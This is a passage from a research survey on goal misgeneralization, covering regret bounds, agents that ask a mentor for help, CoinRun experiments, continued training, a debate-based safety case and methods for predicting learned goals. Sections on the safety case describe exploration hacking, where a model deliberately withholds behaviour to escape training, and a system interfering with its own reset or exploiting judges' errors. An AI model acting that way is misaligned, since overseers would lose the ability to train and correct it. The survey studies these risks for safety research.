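Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two precautions can help. If the system holds constant every attribute that the objective leaves out, gains on a suitable objective are gains in true utility. Regularly updating the objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most can also help, provided the system changes the world slowly and wastes no resources. Combining the two precautions leads to the best state under further assumptions. Neth objects that people use incomplete objectives because they cannot measure everything that matters. He considers it more realistic to stop the system when things get worse, but this requires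 people to notice the decline, which may be delayed or have another cause.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. In inverse reward design, the agent uses this assumption and a prior over possible true rewards to calculate a posterior, the updated probability of each one:

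posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(βw·φ) / Z(w).

Here w lists the weights that a possible true reward gives to features such as grass and lava, and φ records how much of each feature the agent encounters when it follows the written reward in training. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well the designer's other possible rewards would have done. If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava does not affect φ or Z, so the written reward provides no evidence about that weight.

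The agent then has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps and avoids the lava. If the possible weights on lava are −8, 0 and 8, the direct route has an average reward of −6 and the detour has −10, so an agent that maximises the average crosses the lava. In the worst case, where the weight is −8, the direct route has a reward of −22, so a risk-averse agent takes the detour.

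In simple simulations, robots using this approach generally avoided lava even when the designer had not built a detector for it. The approach worked less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. A risk-averse robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method can also fail if the prior rules out every reward function close to the true one. The paper does not prove a bound on regret.

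The agent could instead ask the designer about what it does not know. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions that should be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in new environments.

### Adding the errors

A guarantee about the learned goal bounds regret on the training reward. To turn this into a guarantee about the true goal, a developer needs two more numbers: how much the training reward underestimates the return of the truly best policy, and how much it overestimates the return of the trained agent. Then

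true regret ≤ regret on the training reward + underestimate for the best policy + overestimate for the agent.

The bound follows from three steps, starting from the best policy's true return. Switching to the training reward lowers the return by at most the underestimate. Moving from the best policy to the agent lowers it by at most the regret on the training reward, and switching back to the true reward lowers it by at most the overestimate. If the regret on the training reward is 0.01 and the underestimate and overestimate are each 0.05, the true regret is at most their sum, 0.11. In the chatbot table, the regret on the training reward is 0 but the overestimate is 1.1, so the bound is at least 1.1, which is consistent with the actual regret of 1.

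Small errors can accumulate within an episode. With a discount factor of 0.999, overestimating the reward by 0.0001 at every step of an endless episode adds 0.1 to the return.

Both reward errors also depend on a ratio like the one in the bound for average-return training, in this case how often a policy does something divided by how often the labelled data include it. If rewards range from 0 to 1, each episode is a single decision, and the ratio is at most 900 (as in the earlier example) for both the best policy and the agent, then keeping the two reward terms to a total of 0.09 requires an expected error of at most 0.00005. Using minimax expected regret does not remove this ratio when the reward comes from data.

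*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound for training with a KL penalty. Regret on the penalised objective is at most the product of a constant, the largest such ratio and the variance of the reward error in the labelled data. The largest ratio has to be taken over the policies that are optimal for the learned reward, for the true reward and for every mixture of the two.

Developers can reduce the ratio by collecting labels in the levels the adversary selects. This helps only if the people or programs supplying the labels judge those levels correctly, because if their mistakes are learnable, the agent would learn to simulate its evaluator. Developers must also recheck the reward after each round of training, because the agent's behaviour will have changed. If the guarantee about the reward has a 1 percent chance of failing and the guarantee about training has a 4 percent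 chance, the combined guarantee has up to a 5 percent chance of failing.

The overestimate for the agent is the easier of the two to measure, because developers can run the agent and have trusted judges score a sample of its behavior. They usually cannot do this for the best policy, because they do not have it. They can instead compare the agent with a reference policy, since they can run and score both. The guarantee is then of improvement over the reference policy, and it limits true regret only if developers also know how far the reference policy falls short of the best one.

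## Supervision after deployment

Minimax training covers only the levels an adversary can produce, and a learned reward is reliable only near the data people have labelled. A system deployed outside a game will eventually meet situations that neither covers, and a guarantee for those situations has to rely on feedback during deployment.

The agent can either ask a mentor what to do before it acts in an unfamiliar situation, or act on its own while its developers score its actions and keep training it. Asking can prevent a mistake, whereas further training can only make the agent less likely to repeat one.

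### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why trial and error can fail. An agent has two actions. One leads permanently to a state with high reward, and the other leads permanently to a state with low reward. Nothing the agent observes beforehand distinguishes the actions, so any rule it uses to choose does badly in some environment. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that chooses wrongly loses 1 for every remaining step.

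Most regret guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude this problem, either by assumption or by how they define regret. Some assume that the agent restarts from time to time, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent with the best policy from the state it has already reached, so an agent in Hell has no regret because no policy could do better there. These approaches suit CoinRun, where developers can restart a level after every failure, but they don't suit a vehicle, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

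An agent could also avoid Hell if its designers told it in advance which actions are safe. Plaut et al. study an agent that has no such knowledge and learns only from a mentor.

### Why occasional help is not enough in general

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), considers safety alone. In each of T successive situations, the agent either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor's policy would do. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T steps without one. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's, so it measures how much more likely the agent is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe.

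The agent never observes the payoffs. In reality, people see whether an accident happened, not how probable it was.

By Theorem 4.1, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, meaning one that grows more slowly than T, has worst-case regret that approaches 1 as T grows. So an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is certain to avoid one.

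The proof divides the possible situations into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a separate coin toss decides which is which. The mentor's answer in one section therefore provides no information about any other. If there are many more sections than queries, the agent must guess in most sections and is wrong in about half of those.

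Suppose T is a million, the agent asks 1,000 times, and there are about 31,600 sections on a line of length 1. In the proof, the danger of the wrong action rises from zero at the edge of a section to a peak in the middle. With a maximum slope of 1, the wrong action has an average probability of 0.000008 of causing a catastrophe. The agent takes the wrong action about 484,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is about 2 percent.

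The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that an agent that always acted wrongly would still have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The proof requires a mentor whose policy can follow any sequence of coin tosses. Real mentors are usually more predictable, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

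The VC dimension is one of two measures used for how hard a class of policies is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of two actions is produced by some policy in the class. For example, a class might contain policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", one for each value of c. In a single situation, a policy can either brake or not, depending on c. In two situations with obstacles at different distances, no policy in the class brakes for the farther obstacle but not for the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1.

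The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when it chooses each new situation after seeing what the learner did. For the braking policies it is infinite, because the adversary can always pick a distance between those already settled. The theorem therefore requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and a limit on how much more probable the environment can make any set of situations than a fixed baseline distribution does. This limit prevents the environment from singling out a few situations too precisely.

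Under either assumption, Theorem 5.2 gives an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both approach zero as T grows. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a representative list and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights. But before taking the proposed action, it checks whether the mentor chose that action in a similar earlier situation, and asks the mentor if not.

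The total risk approaches zero, which is a stronger result than a falling average risk. However, a particular agent does not necessarily become safer with every step. The designers choose how readily the agent asks based on the planned number of steps, and a longer deployment requires a stricter definition of "similar".

### From harmless mistakes to irreversible ones

A useful agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee for both through three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. Below, T is a million, the mentor's policy class has a Littlestone dimension of 5, and a single number describes each situation.

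The proof starts with a learner that is given the right answer after every step. If the mentor's policy is in the class, this learner makes at most 5 mistakes. Over a million steps it would need a million queries, so the new algorithm queries the mentor at random, in about 31,600 steps, and learns only from those. In the queried steps, the learner makes at most 5 mistakes on average. Since these are a random sample of all the steps, multiplying by 1,000,000/31,600 gives a bound of about 158 mistakes overall, also on average.

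Next, the algorithm has to limit the risk that each of those mistakes adds. It asks for help unless the situation is within a distance r of an earlier one where it asked under this rule and the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If using the mentor's action from a nearby situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance, each unaided mistake adds at most Lr. With L equal to 1 and r equal to 0.001, the 158 mistakes add at most 0.158 to the total risk. The rule adds about 2,000 queries, since a line of length 1 holds roughly 1,000 points that far apart and there are two actions.

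Finally, they show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when errors are irreversible. They measure the difference as regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts alone. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows with every step after that.

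The proof uses a hypothetical in which the mentor takes over in the states the agent reaches. Regret then splits into two parts. One is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would in the same states, which is small because the agent makes few mistakes. The other is how much less the mentor would earn from the agent's states than from the mentor's own. Here the earlier "risk of catastrophe" is the chance that a wrong action sends the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. The agent can lose at most 1 per step afterwards, so this part is at most T times the total risk.

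In the example, the total regret is therefore at most about 158 + 1,000,000 × 0.158, or about 158,000, which is 16 percent of the highest possible reward. With a trillion steps, the same calculation gives 0.5 percent, and the agent asks in about one step in a thousand.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with irreversible errors and infinitely many states. Two earlier guarantees that used outside help assumed finitely many states, and their regret bounds grew in proportion to the number of states. With finitely many states, an agent could eventually ask about every one, which is impossible if the same state never occurs twice.

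The guarantee does not require an optimal mentor, but it ensures only that the agent does as well as the mentor. If the mentor would run past the coin, an agent with no regret may do so too.

### The price in queries

Ignoring constants, the regret and the number of queries both grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the dimension, meaning the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. The table illustrates this growth.

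| Dimension n | Exponent | Queries in a million steps | Queries in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 (3 percent) | 5.6 million (0.6 percent) |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 (10 percent) | 32 million (3 percent) |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 (53 percent) | 390 million (39 percent) |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 (93 percent) | 900 million (90 percent) |

With 10 dimensions, a deployment must run about 4 million times as long to halve its rate of queries. The 2024 algorithm needed even more queries, about 100,000 in a million steps for one dimension.

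The number of queries is large because the answers have to cover the space of situations. Covering a line of length 1 with points spaced 0.001 apart takes about 1,000 points, and covering a square with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes about a million. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier result with recoverable errors has exactly the same exponent, so irreversible errors do not seem to be the cause. They suggest that a set of examples collected before deployment could replace many of the queries.

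Their algorithm is also impractical as it stands. It needs a list of policies that approximates the whole class, which takes a lot of computation to produce, and it assumes that the agent fully observes its situation.

### Would a measure of similarity notice a moved coin?

Both papers rely on an assumption called local generalization: what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar situation. Formally, let μ(s, a) be the payoff of action a in situation s, and let π be the mentor's policy. Then for any two situations s and s′,

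|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

The left side is the loss from taking in s the action the mentor took in s′. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a class with a finite VC dimension.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the designers measure distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how to describe each situation in full, only the exact distance to the nearest relevant earlier situation. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector (a program that flags inputs unlike those seen before), which nobody has built.

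In CoinRun, the coin occupies few pixels. Two screens that differ only in the coin's position are therefore close in pixel distance, although the right actions may differ completely. If the screens are 0.01 apart and copying the action from one to the other raises the risk by 0.5, L must be at least 50. In the earlier example, that raises the bound on total risk from 0.158 to 7.9, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

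A network could learn a better measure of distance, based on its internal features (the numbers it computes from the screen). But training may not lead it to compute anything about the coin. If both screens produce the same features, the distance between them is zero. The agent will then not ask for help, however strict the threshold is, and no value of L can satisfy the assumption.

Work on image recognition suggests that this is a common problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that networks trained only on familiar classes are the wrong tool for recognising unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that distinguish the vehicles. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the ability to detect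 an artefact in an image varies more with the artefact's colour for feature-based detectors than for detectors based on the network's confidence.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a "weak" agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, which taught it to run right, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels where the coin was placed at random. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, it took the mentor's action for a single step, but it did not learn from the mentor's answers.

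The first five triggers used the weak agent's own uncertainty. Its network gives each possible action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The agent asked when the highest probability or logit was low, when the probability or logit of the action it had drawn was low, or when the probabilities were spread widely over the actions. The researchers set each threshold from the values seen in training. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, made the agent ask in about 20 percent of steps.

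The agent performed better with any of the five triggers than it did without help, even when it asked rarely, and the triggers worked about equally well. But they usually fired after the mistake. The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

This is a natural result of learning the wrong goal. The weak agent practised running right throughout its training, and a coin along the way doesn't make that action any less practised. A trigger based on uncertainty can detect that an agent lacks a skill, but an agent with a misgeneralized goal keeps its skill.

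The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, which trains a separate network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible. An observation that lands far from the centre counts as unfamiliar. Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the uncertainty triggers when applied to the weak agent's internal features, but only barely when applied to the raw screen.

Asking for help at random beat all five uncertainty triggers and roughly matched both versions of Deep SVDD. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come before the agent reaches the coin. If an agent asks at a random 10 percent of steps and takes 50 steps to reach the coin, the chance that it gets no help on the way is about 0.5 percent. Deep SVDD with internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin.

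To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to ask. A real developer could not do this because the deployment levels would be unknown. Both networks far outperformed every other trigger, but in different ways.

| What the trained trigger observed | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
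|---|---|---|
| The raw screen | 11.4 percent of the time | 0 percent |
| The weak agent's internal features | 6.1 percent of the time | 13.4 percent |

The trigger that observed the screen had learned to request help with the coin. The one that observed internal features requested help near ledges instead, where the coin often lay and where the mentor could steer the jump. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the weak agent's network does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence makes this plausible but does not prove it, since a trigger might fail to use information that is present. Langosco and colleagues' agent collected the coin slightly more often than chance, so such networks may retain some information about it.

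The experiment tests whether current networks provide the measure of similarity that the theorem of Plaut and his co-authors requires, and in CoinRun they did not. It does not test the theorem itself, because the theorem's agent starts without a policy, learns from every answer, and asks for help in some familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones.

### Triggers in other tasks

In a follow-up study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used 19 environments to compare 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert. They trained and tested more than 2,600 decision rules. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again performed well. Logit-based triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

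The study also confirmed that an agent's internal features may help little. When the researchers trained triggers on the 19 test environments, triggers that received the raw observation did better in 15 of them than triggers that received only internal features or action probabilities. However, the study's version of CoinRun changed the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, so its results concern lost competence at least as much as wrong goals.

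Danesh and colleagues also address how to choose a threshold before deployment, when neither the expert nor the new situations are available. They train a deliberately weakened agent on a few training levels, use the fully trained agent as its expert, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. Methods that used this procedure ranked first in 14 of the 19 environments. CoinRun was one of two environments where knowing the true test results would have led to a noticeably better choice.

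Advice can also do harm if the adviser is poor. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used small language models to advise an agent in simple navigation tasks. The agent did worse when it asked for advice at every step than when it never asked. A selective rule improved results in one of two tasks with about 80 requests instead of 3,400, but it did no better than making the same number of requests early on. When the rule used an error margin from their theorem, the margin was so wide that the agent never asked.

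### Training that continues in deployment

The other procedure accepts that the agent will make mistakes and relies on correcting it quickly. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, says this could be enough in low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before its developers can retrain it.

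When conditions change, the agent may behave badly for a while, but its behaviour adapts as its developers train it on the new situations. They don't need to anticipate these situations, because they train on them as they occur. For example, if CoinRun agents kept receiving reward for touching coins after the coins moved, training would start to favour seeking the coins.

Christiano's target is a total loss over T decisions of no more than about Dk√T, compared with an aligned system. Here D is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the total value obtained, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards, and k is the delay, in decisions, before training can take account of a result. If D is 1 and k is 10, the limit is about 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and about 10,000 over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision.

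If we start with a system that makes every decision well and replace its decisions one at a time, in order, with the real system's, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each replacement. Training on each result aims to reduce exactly these losses, so a standard guarantee for learning from a stream of examples would bound their sum.

That guarantee holds for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects, but does not prove, that a similar bound will hold for neural networks in practice, provided that the aligned system is not much harder to find by training than the unaligned one. He also assumes a good objective, and considers finding one the main difficulty.

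### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds this argument into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system is a language-model agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

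The agent's reward comes from debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a model that imitates human judgement picks the winner. Debate is meant to make honest answers the best strategy even on questions that people could not judge unaided. The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, so it does not use Friedl and colleagues' distinction between honesty and truth.

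A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When the debaters play close to their best strategies, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a stated limit during deployment.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the third claim, debates would assess every answer and action in deployment, and the developers would regularly retrain the system with the original reward. In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI argues that this handles goal misgeneralization well enough in low-stakes settings, if the reward is right. The developers only have to bound errors, so they don't need to define or detect a wrong goal.

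Buhl and colleagues suggest a total loss of about Dk√T + DεT over T decisions, where ε is the error rate that remains after training. The first term is the loss from adapting, and the second is the loss from errors that training never removes. With D = 1, k = 10 and ε = 1 percent, the bound for 10,000 decisions is 1,000 + 100, or 11 percent of the 10,000 at stake. For a million decisions, it is 10,000 + 10,000, or 2 percent.

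### When one mistake is too many

Suppose continued training holds the error rate at 1 percent over 10,000 decisions. The expected number of mistakes is then 100. If each mistake loses at most 1/10,000 of the total value at stake, the expected loss is at most 1 percent of that value.

Now suppose that any mistake could be irreversible. If mistakes are independent, the chance of making 10,000 decisions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴³. Retraining after the first mistake comes too late. In Christiano's bound, D now equals everything at stake, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it.

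The problem remains even if most mistakes are harmless. If 1 mistake in 1,000 is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible mistake in 10,000 decisions is about 10 percent. For that chance to fall to 1 percent, irreversible mistakes must occur in no more than about 1 decision in a million. Showing this by testing would take about 3 million decisions without an irreversible mistake, for 95 percent confidence.

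Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions, Z, a serious harm would require. They assume that the system uses its errors as harmfully as it can. If sabotaging a research paper took 500 bad actions in one run, a system that made about 100 errors per run would be unlikely to manage it.

For this step, a developer would have to show that the limit on mistakes holds within each run, not just on average, and that mistakes in different runs cannot add up. A system could make no mistakes in four runs of 10,000 decisions and 500 in the fifth, and its average error rate would still be 1 percent. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop mistakes from adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the system might interfere with the reset, and that misleading statements that are not false could do damage slowly.

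A low-stakes setting can be dangerous even without any irreversible mistake. Christiano describes a world whose safeguards force every large change to happen in thousands of small steps. Things can still go badly wrong there if people cannot understand what each step does. Continued training helps only if it gives low reward to the small steps that make up a harmful change.

### The exploration assumption

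Training can reinforce only behaviour that a system produces. An agent that always runs right may never go back for a coin it has missed, so training never rewards it for going back. If it goes back once in a million episodes on average, it has about a 1 percent chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 episodes.

A more capable system might engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding certain behaviour so that training does not reinforce it. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models could fail this way.

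The debate safety case therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the system is not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain one and call this a major gap. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and use it to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Another is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence that it was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues also expect to need new interpretability methods.

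A guarantee about exploration would be easier to state than one about goals, because it concerns reward on a specified objective. But if the reward is wrong, thorough exploration would be harmful, since the system would find more ways to exploit the errors. In a high-stakes setting, exploration could itself be the irreversible mistake, as in Heaven or Hell.

### Proposals for high stakes

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to extend their argument to irreversible decisions. The first is to assess actions before the system takes them. The system would propose several candidate actions, and debate would keep the error rate among them low. If each candidate is bad with probability 1 percent and the errors are independent, the chance that three candidates are all bad is 1 in a million.

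However, candidates from one network are unlikely to be independent. If the network has learned to run right, all three candidates may be moves to the right. The approach also needs a way to pick out the good candidate when there is one. The authors expect it to help keep errors rare but not to solve the whole problem.

The second is to reuse the methods that would provide an exploration guarantee. A method that could find the contexts in which a model behaves badly might also generate training data similar enough to deployment data to leave little distribution shift. They also think it plausible that judges make fewer errors about the most serious matters, which would leave mostly minor errors. They present both as research directions and say that current techniques do not support a strong safety case even when the stakes are low.

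### Choosing between the two procedures

| | Asking a mentor | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| When feedback arrives | Before the action | After the action |
| What the theory bounds | The total shortfall from the mentor, including irreversible errors | The total loss, if no single decision matters much |
| Feedback needed | A falling share of steps, but still most of them when situations have many dimensions | An assessment of every decision, in the debate proposal |
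| Main assumptions | A learnable mentor policy and an exact measure of similarity | A reliable reward, sufficient exploration and prompt retraining |
| Status for neural networks | No proof, and poor results with learned similarity in CoinRun | No proof, because the known bound needs convexity |

The agent has to wait for a mentor's answer before continuing, so the mentor's time limits how fast it can work. In continued training, the judges have until the next update to respond, and they can be automated. The agent would then learn the automated judges' systematic errors.

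A developer could combine the two by requiring approval for every irreversible action, however familiar the situation looks, and using continued training for everything else. If 50 of 10,000 decisions are irreversible, the agent makes 50 requests for approval. This requires a way to recognise irreversible actions in advance, but no measure of how familiar each situation is. The rule for recognising them should not rely on the agent's own features, because a network that has learned nothing about coins may also have learned nothing about what makes an action irreversible.

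## Predicting the learned goal from the training procedure

The guarantees so far do not depend on knowing which goal an agent will learn, but a developer could instead try to predict it. Unlike the indifferent procedure in Lemma 1, real training favours some of the agents that fit it over others. Proving which ones it favours could show that ambiguous training is safe in some cases, and in others it would identify the proxy to train against.

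### Mazes with coloured shapes

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how well such predictions work. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. The agents saw only pixels. Their reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

Brown and Young first trained 108 agents. Some trained on a single goal for 3 million steps, and the others trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for another 3 million. They trained 190 more agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object with no reward, for a total of 298.

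Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The set included one colour and two shapes that had never appeared on a goal. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either.

Training had not directly constrained these choices, so they could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicted its more frequent choice in the rest. When near-ties were left out, the predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, averaged over all the agents, so most choices fitted a consistent ranking.

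The 108 agents trained without distractors showed how these rankings depend on training. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. One exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red to diamonds. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the stages could then change the final preferences considerably, but it had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

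### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent variables. A fitted table, the saliency matrix, converts these into values for four colours and six shapes. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If a maze contains objects with values a and b, the predicted probability of reaching the first one is

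eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The method then simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers (the latent variables). Let p be the predicted probability of reaching the training goal. The simulation takes 100 steps of gradient ascent, each of which changes the numbers in the direction that most increases p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is greatest when p is one half, and τ sets its weight. A second stage starts from the resulting numbers.

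An outer loop adjusts 57 quantities (the matrix, τ and a common starting value for the latent variables) until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. All the agents share these quantities, so predictions for two agents differ only because their training differed.

If there is no distractor, a stage of training has a simple result. The goal's value moves to 1/τ, and everything else changes according to its similarity to the goal:

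new value of x = old value of x + (1/τ − old value of goal) × similarity(x, goal) / similarity(goal, goal).

The similarities come from the saliency matrix. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value ends at about 1.43. At that value, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal 81 percent of the time when no other object is present.

For an agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, the published parameters start blue at −0.92 and diamond at −0.65, so the blue diamond starts at −1.57 and has to rise by 3.00. Its similarity is 5.09 to blue, 3.75 to diamond and 8.84 to itself. Blue therefore gains 3.00 × 5.09/8.84, or 1.73, and diamond gains 1.27.

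When the second stage begins, the red cross has a value of −1.74, which has to rise by 3.17. Its similarity to itself is 12.57, but its similarities to blue and diamond are only −0.60 and −0.44, so raising its value lowers blue's by 0.15 and diamond's by 0.11. The table also shows an agent trained only on the red cross.

| Feature | Start | After blue diamond | After blue diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
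|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −1.05 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | −0.75 |
| Red | −1.11 | −1.16 | −0.12 | −0.19 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.58 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In a maze containing a red cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the two-stage agent goes to the cross 50 percent of the time and to the diamond 38 percent. For the agent trained only on the red cross, it predicts 78 and 3 percent. The two-stage agent keeps its old goal, the diamond, because the diamond never appeared in the second stage, so the agent was never penalized for pursuing it. In the experiment, the agent trained on these two goals did keep strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

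The same formula explains why order matters when the goals share a feature. If the first goal is a red diamond, red already has a value of 0.67 when training on the red cross begins. The value of the red cross then has to rise less, so cross ends at 0.28, compared with 1.30 in the reverse order.

### How accurate the predictions are

The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes, where lower is better. It compares the full method with a version that ignores the order of the stages, a version that uses only the last stage, and a guess that gives every outcome the same probability.

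| Agents predicted | Full method | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents used for fitting | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.204 | 0.368 |
| Agents held out at random | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Two-stage agents, after fitting only one-stage agents | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Agents trained with distractors, after fitting only agents without | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

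The method clearly extends to kinds of training it was not fitted to. Knowing about the earlier training stage improves its predictions a lot. Knowing the order adds little on average, although order matters greatly for some pairs of goals.

On the agents used for fitting, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71 percent of cases that were not near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached an object. The version that ignores order scored 87.10 and 78.58 percent on the same two measures.

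A better simulation of training could remove only part of the error. When the researchers fitted feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, instead of predicting them from training, the divergence was still 0.125. Some of the remaining error must therefore come from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of separate values for colour and shape.

### The same training with a different seed

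Brown and Young trained each agent once, so their results do not show how much the outcome would vary if the same training were repeated. The earlier *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured this variation by training over 1,000 agents. It began with the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, in which the trained agent must choose between a red line and a yellow gem.

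Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze so that one training run took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When choosing between the yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

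The explanation is that an image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and the choice makes no difference in training. Agents that rely on the green channel can still see a green line but not a red one. With plain black backgrounds, about half the agents preferred a red line and about half preferred a green one. This preference explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly agents favoured the yellow gem over the red line.

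A further 512 agents, trained on a white line, included some outliers, but only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If 1 run in 512 produces such an agent, a developer who repeats the training ten times has about a 2 percent chance of seeing one. A 95 percent chance would require about 1,500 runs.

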